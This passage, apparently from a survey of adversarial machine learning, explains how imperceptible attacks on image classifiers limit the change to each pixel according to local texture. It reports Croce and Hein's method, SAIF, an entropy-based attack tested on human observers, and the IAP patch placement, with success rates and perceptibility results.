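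Some attacks set a separate limit for each pixel, based on its surroundings. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compute how much each colour value varies among a pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and again among the pixel and its two vertical neighbours. They take the smaller of the two standard deviations and call its square root σ. A colour value x may then change by at most κ·σ·x, where κ is a constant. With κ = 0.4, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the limits for a value of 0.5 could look like this:

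| Surroundings | Horizontal variation | Vertical variation | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly grainy wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 grey levels |
| Sharp vertical edge | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Foliage | 0.20 | 0.15 | 20 grey levels |

Using the smaller variation protects straight horizontal and vertical edges, where a stray pixel is easy to spot. The attack also scales a pixel's three colours up or down together, which mostly changes its brightness rather than its hue. To choose pixels, it brightens and darkens each one separately by the largest amount allowed and tests the effect. It then tries random combinations, favouring the pixels with the strongest effects.

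An attacker who changes each pixel less has to change more pixels. In one ImageNet example, an attack with no limit on how much each pixel could change altered 0.04% of the pixels, or about 20, and left clearly visible dots. An attack with limits that varied across the image altered 2.7%, or about 1,350, and Croce and Hein judged the result imperceptible. A third attack also altered 2.7% but applied the same limit to every pixel, and its changes were still visible.

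The extra pixels do not fully make up for the limits. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the unrestricted attack reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing ten pixels, while the hidden attack reduced it to 52.4% by changing up to 100. A gradient version of the hidden attack lowered accuracy to 27.6%, but it always used all 100 pixels and its changes were easier to see. Reducing κ to 0.25 made the changes less visible but also made the attack less successful.

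*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar trade-off for an attack that limits both the number of changed coordinates and the size of each change. The attack made an ImageNet network choose a preset wrong label for every test image by changing 600 coordinates by up to 100 grey levels. With a limit of 10 grey levels, it needed 5,000 coordinates. Imtiaz and colleagues call the attack imperceptible but concede that its changes are slightly noticeable on plain areas such as a beige couch. Like Croce and Hein, they relied on their own inspection of the images.

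Göpfert and colleagues tested the idea on human observers. Their attack alters only pixels where the local entropy, a measure of how varied the nearby grey values are, exceeds a threshold. Participants judged these images identical to the originals much more often than images from an ordinary iterative attack. They almost always recognised identical pairs as identical, so false alarms do not explain the result. Both attacks aimed for 99% confidence in a chosen wrong label, which takes a larger perturbation than just causing an error.

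Placement can also hide a patch, a block of neighbouring pixels that the attacker changes together. *IAP* (2025) chooses a location where changes are hard to see and limits their visibility during the attack. When shown pairs of images, 28 people with a background in machine learning identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% is not comparable with the 50% expected from guessing in a forced choice between two images.
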